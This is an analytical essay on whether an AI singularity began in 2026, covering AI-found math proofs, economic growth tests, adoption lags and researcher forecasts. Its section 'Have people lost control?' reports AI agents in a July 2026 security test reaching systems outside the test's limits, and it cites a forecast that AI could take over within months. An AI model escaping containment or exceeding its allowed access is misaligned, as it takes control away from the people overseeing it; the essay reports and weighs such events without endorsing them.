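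For 1,024 rows, n^2.25 is about 5.9 million, or 181 times fewer operations than the school method. But an exponent only describes how the number of operations grows with size and leaves out any constant factor. If a new method took 1,000 × n^2.25 operations, it would be more than five times slower than the school method at this size and would become faster only above 10,000 rows. ITHome notes that memory access, parallel processing and chip design also affect the real speed. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says that ChatGPT will not suddenly become faster as a result.

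Someone may yet turn the October result into useful code, and according to Root.cz, fast implementations could greatly affect the cost of training AI. So far, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is the better example of AI speeding up AI development, and it did not depend on a lower exponent. If the November result holds in full, it limits self-improvement, because no AI, however intelligent, could push the exponent below 2.25.

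### Mathematical ability and self-improvement

None of these proofs changed the model that found it, and knowing that the permanent is hard to calculate does not help anyone train a better model. A machine can also surpass every person in one field without being able to improve itself. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but people continued to design new ones.

Mathematical results can also be checked quickly and reliably, which is often not true of results in AI research. Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but it made almost no progress in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's skill at frontier AI research, and its mathematical ability clearly did not make up for those limits.

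OpenAI argues that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and combine ideas from distant fields should be useful in other sciences, and above all in AI research. This is plausible, and the growing contribution of agents to research at Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with it. But the claim about AI research needs evidence from AI research, which a proof about points in a plane cannot provide.

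Aaronson thinks sceptics should concede more than this. In his essay *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (15 September 2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier he and his colleagues expected clear warning signs before AI took over the world, such as agents breaking out of containment and AI solving major mathematical problems. They said that would be the time to panic. Now that both have happened, he objects to people who replace each sign with a harder one. Tabarrok (2026), writing under the same title, quotes Aaronson's conclusion that the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, though he still does chores such as unloading the dishwasher.

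Aaronson is right that the news of 2026 would have looked to people in 2006 like the start of a singularity. But they could reasonably have assumed that a machine able to solve such problems would also be superhuman at most other intellectual work, including designing better machines. Models' abilities turned out to be much more uneven, so the same news is now weaker evidence of self-improvement. Aaronson leaves room for this, as he hoped after the November proofs for "merely" a singularity in hard mathematics, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026).

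### Have people lost control?

In July 2026, AI agents in a security test reached systems outside its limits. Aaronson considered this one of the warning signs that sceptics had asked for. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was only part of what a singularity would involve. The agents were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. In a singularity, he would also expect AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself.

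Crowcroft blames the people who ran the test. He told Live Science that they had not properly isolated the agents, a precaution that engineers in health care and finance take routinely. If he is right, the incident is better evidence of poor security than of a new kind of intelligence. That is only partly reassuring, because a leading AI company made the mistake, and the margin for error will shrink as agents become more capable.

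Vinge's singularity requires people to lose control irreversibly. The July incident falls well short of that, because people regained control and OpenAI later paused its training. But it counts against the idea that AI must have goals of its own before it can escape supervision.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether rapid progress in computing was about to cause explosive economic growth. He set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of 20% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

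In his model, an explosion happens if computers keep getting cheaper and can readily replace other inputs, especially human labour. That would leave several traces in economic statistics:

- Productivity and wages would grow faster and faster.
- Machines, software and other capital would earn a rising share of all income.
- The stock of capital would grow ever faster compared with output, while the price of capital goods fell at an increasing rate.
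- Information technology would make up more of that capital, and consumers would spend more of their money on information.

Most of these signs were missing from the data Nordhaus had. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that they implied a singularity was many decades away at the earliest.

More recent growth figures look ordinary. The US economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025. Output per hour of work rose by 2% to 3%, which is healthy but no faster than in the internet boom around 2000. No large economy was growing at close to 20% in 2026.

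Investment has changed much more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion, more than 1% of US GDP, on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Anthropic has committed to spending more than twice that amount in future years. Companies are spending this much because they expect AI to be extremely valuable, but that doesn't show it already is, and investors have been too optimistic about new technologies before.

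Falling computer prices drive the explosion in Nordhaus's model, but prices may now be rising. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussing an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, expects AI's demand for computing power to drive up the price of computers as the world gets "deeper into the singularity". Patel argues that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive. Higher prices would count against an explosion under Nordhaus's test, but the test does not account for a shortage caused by the success of AI. A chip that did ten times as much useful work could cost five times as much and still make intellectual labour cheaper.

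### The reply that adoption takes time

According to the US Census Bureau, about a quarter of US businesses use AI, so even a very capable model would have a limited effect on national statistics. If those businesses produced a quarter of the country's output and became 10% more productive over five years, national output would be 2.5% higher, which would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. Economists could easily miss an effect of that size or attribute it to something else.

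Axios likewise argues that even if an intelligence explosion happened inside the laboratories, companies would still have to reorganise their work, governments would need to develop expertise, and workers would have to learn when to trust the systems. People who have already adopted AI also face bottlenecks. Programmers on GitHub, for example, wrote far more code but finished only slightly more software.

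This is a good reply to the argument that slow economic growth rules out rapid self-improvement. A feedback loop at Anthropic could become much stronger over six months without affecting US growth. But the delay is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the singularity has arrived. Kurzweil's version transforms human life, and Vinge's makes the future impossible to foresee. A process that has so far transformed a few companies and university departments might lead to either, but it has not done so yet.

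### What researchers expect

In 2025, interviewers asked 25 AI researchers about automating AI research. All but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 considered it a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The interviewers approached prominent researchers at frontier companies and leading universities rather than a random sample, so the results don't show how common these views are in the field. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at companies.

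The interviews were also about what could happen. Someone can think an intelligence explosion is possible and alarming while believing it is years away or may never come.

Clark has predicted that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In November 2026, after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, several forecasters predicted earlier dates than they had before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the estimate it cites from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed down. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers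 to pause.

These people take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but their forecasts imply that it has not fully arrived. Clark would have no reason to name 2028 if AI could already build its successor without people. Likewise, Musk said in March 2026 that full automation might come by the end of the year, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

A forecast of this kind is compatible with some claims that the singularity has begun. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the transition was in its early stages, although he did not expect people and machines to merge until around 2045. Altman could likewise believe that the world has entered a long process whose most important step is still to come. He would then be using "singularity" to mean the approach to autonomous self-improvement, while most forecasters are trying to predict when autonomous self-improvement will arrive.

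The forecasts could be badly wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz thinks many of the changes in November were overdue, because people had not taken the companies' earlier statements seriously enough, but he worries that some are now overreacting. Many people in the industry still think they can influence the outcome. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI laboratories have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress, which they would have little reason to do if they thought it was already beyond human control.
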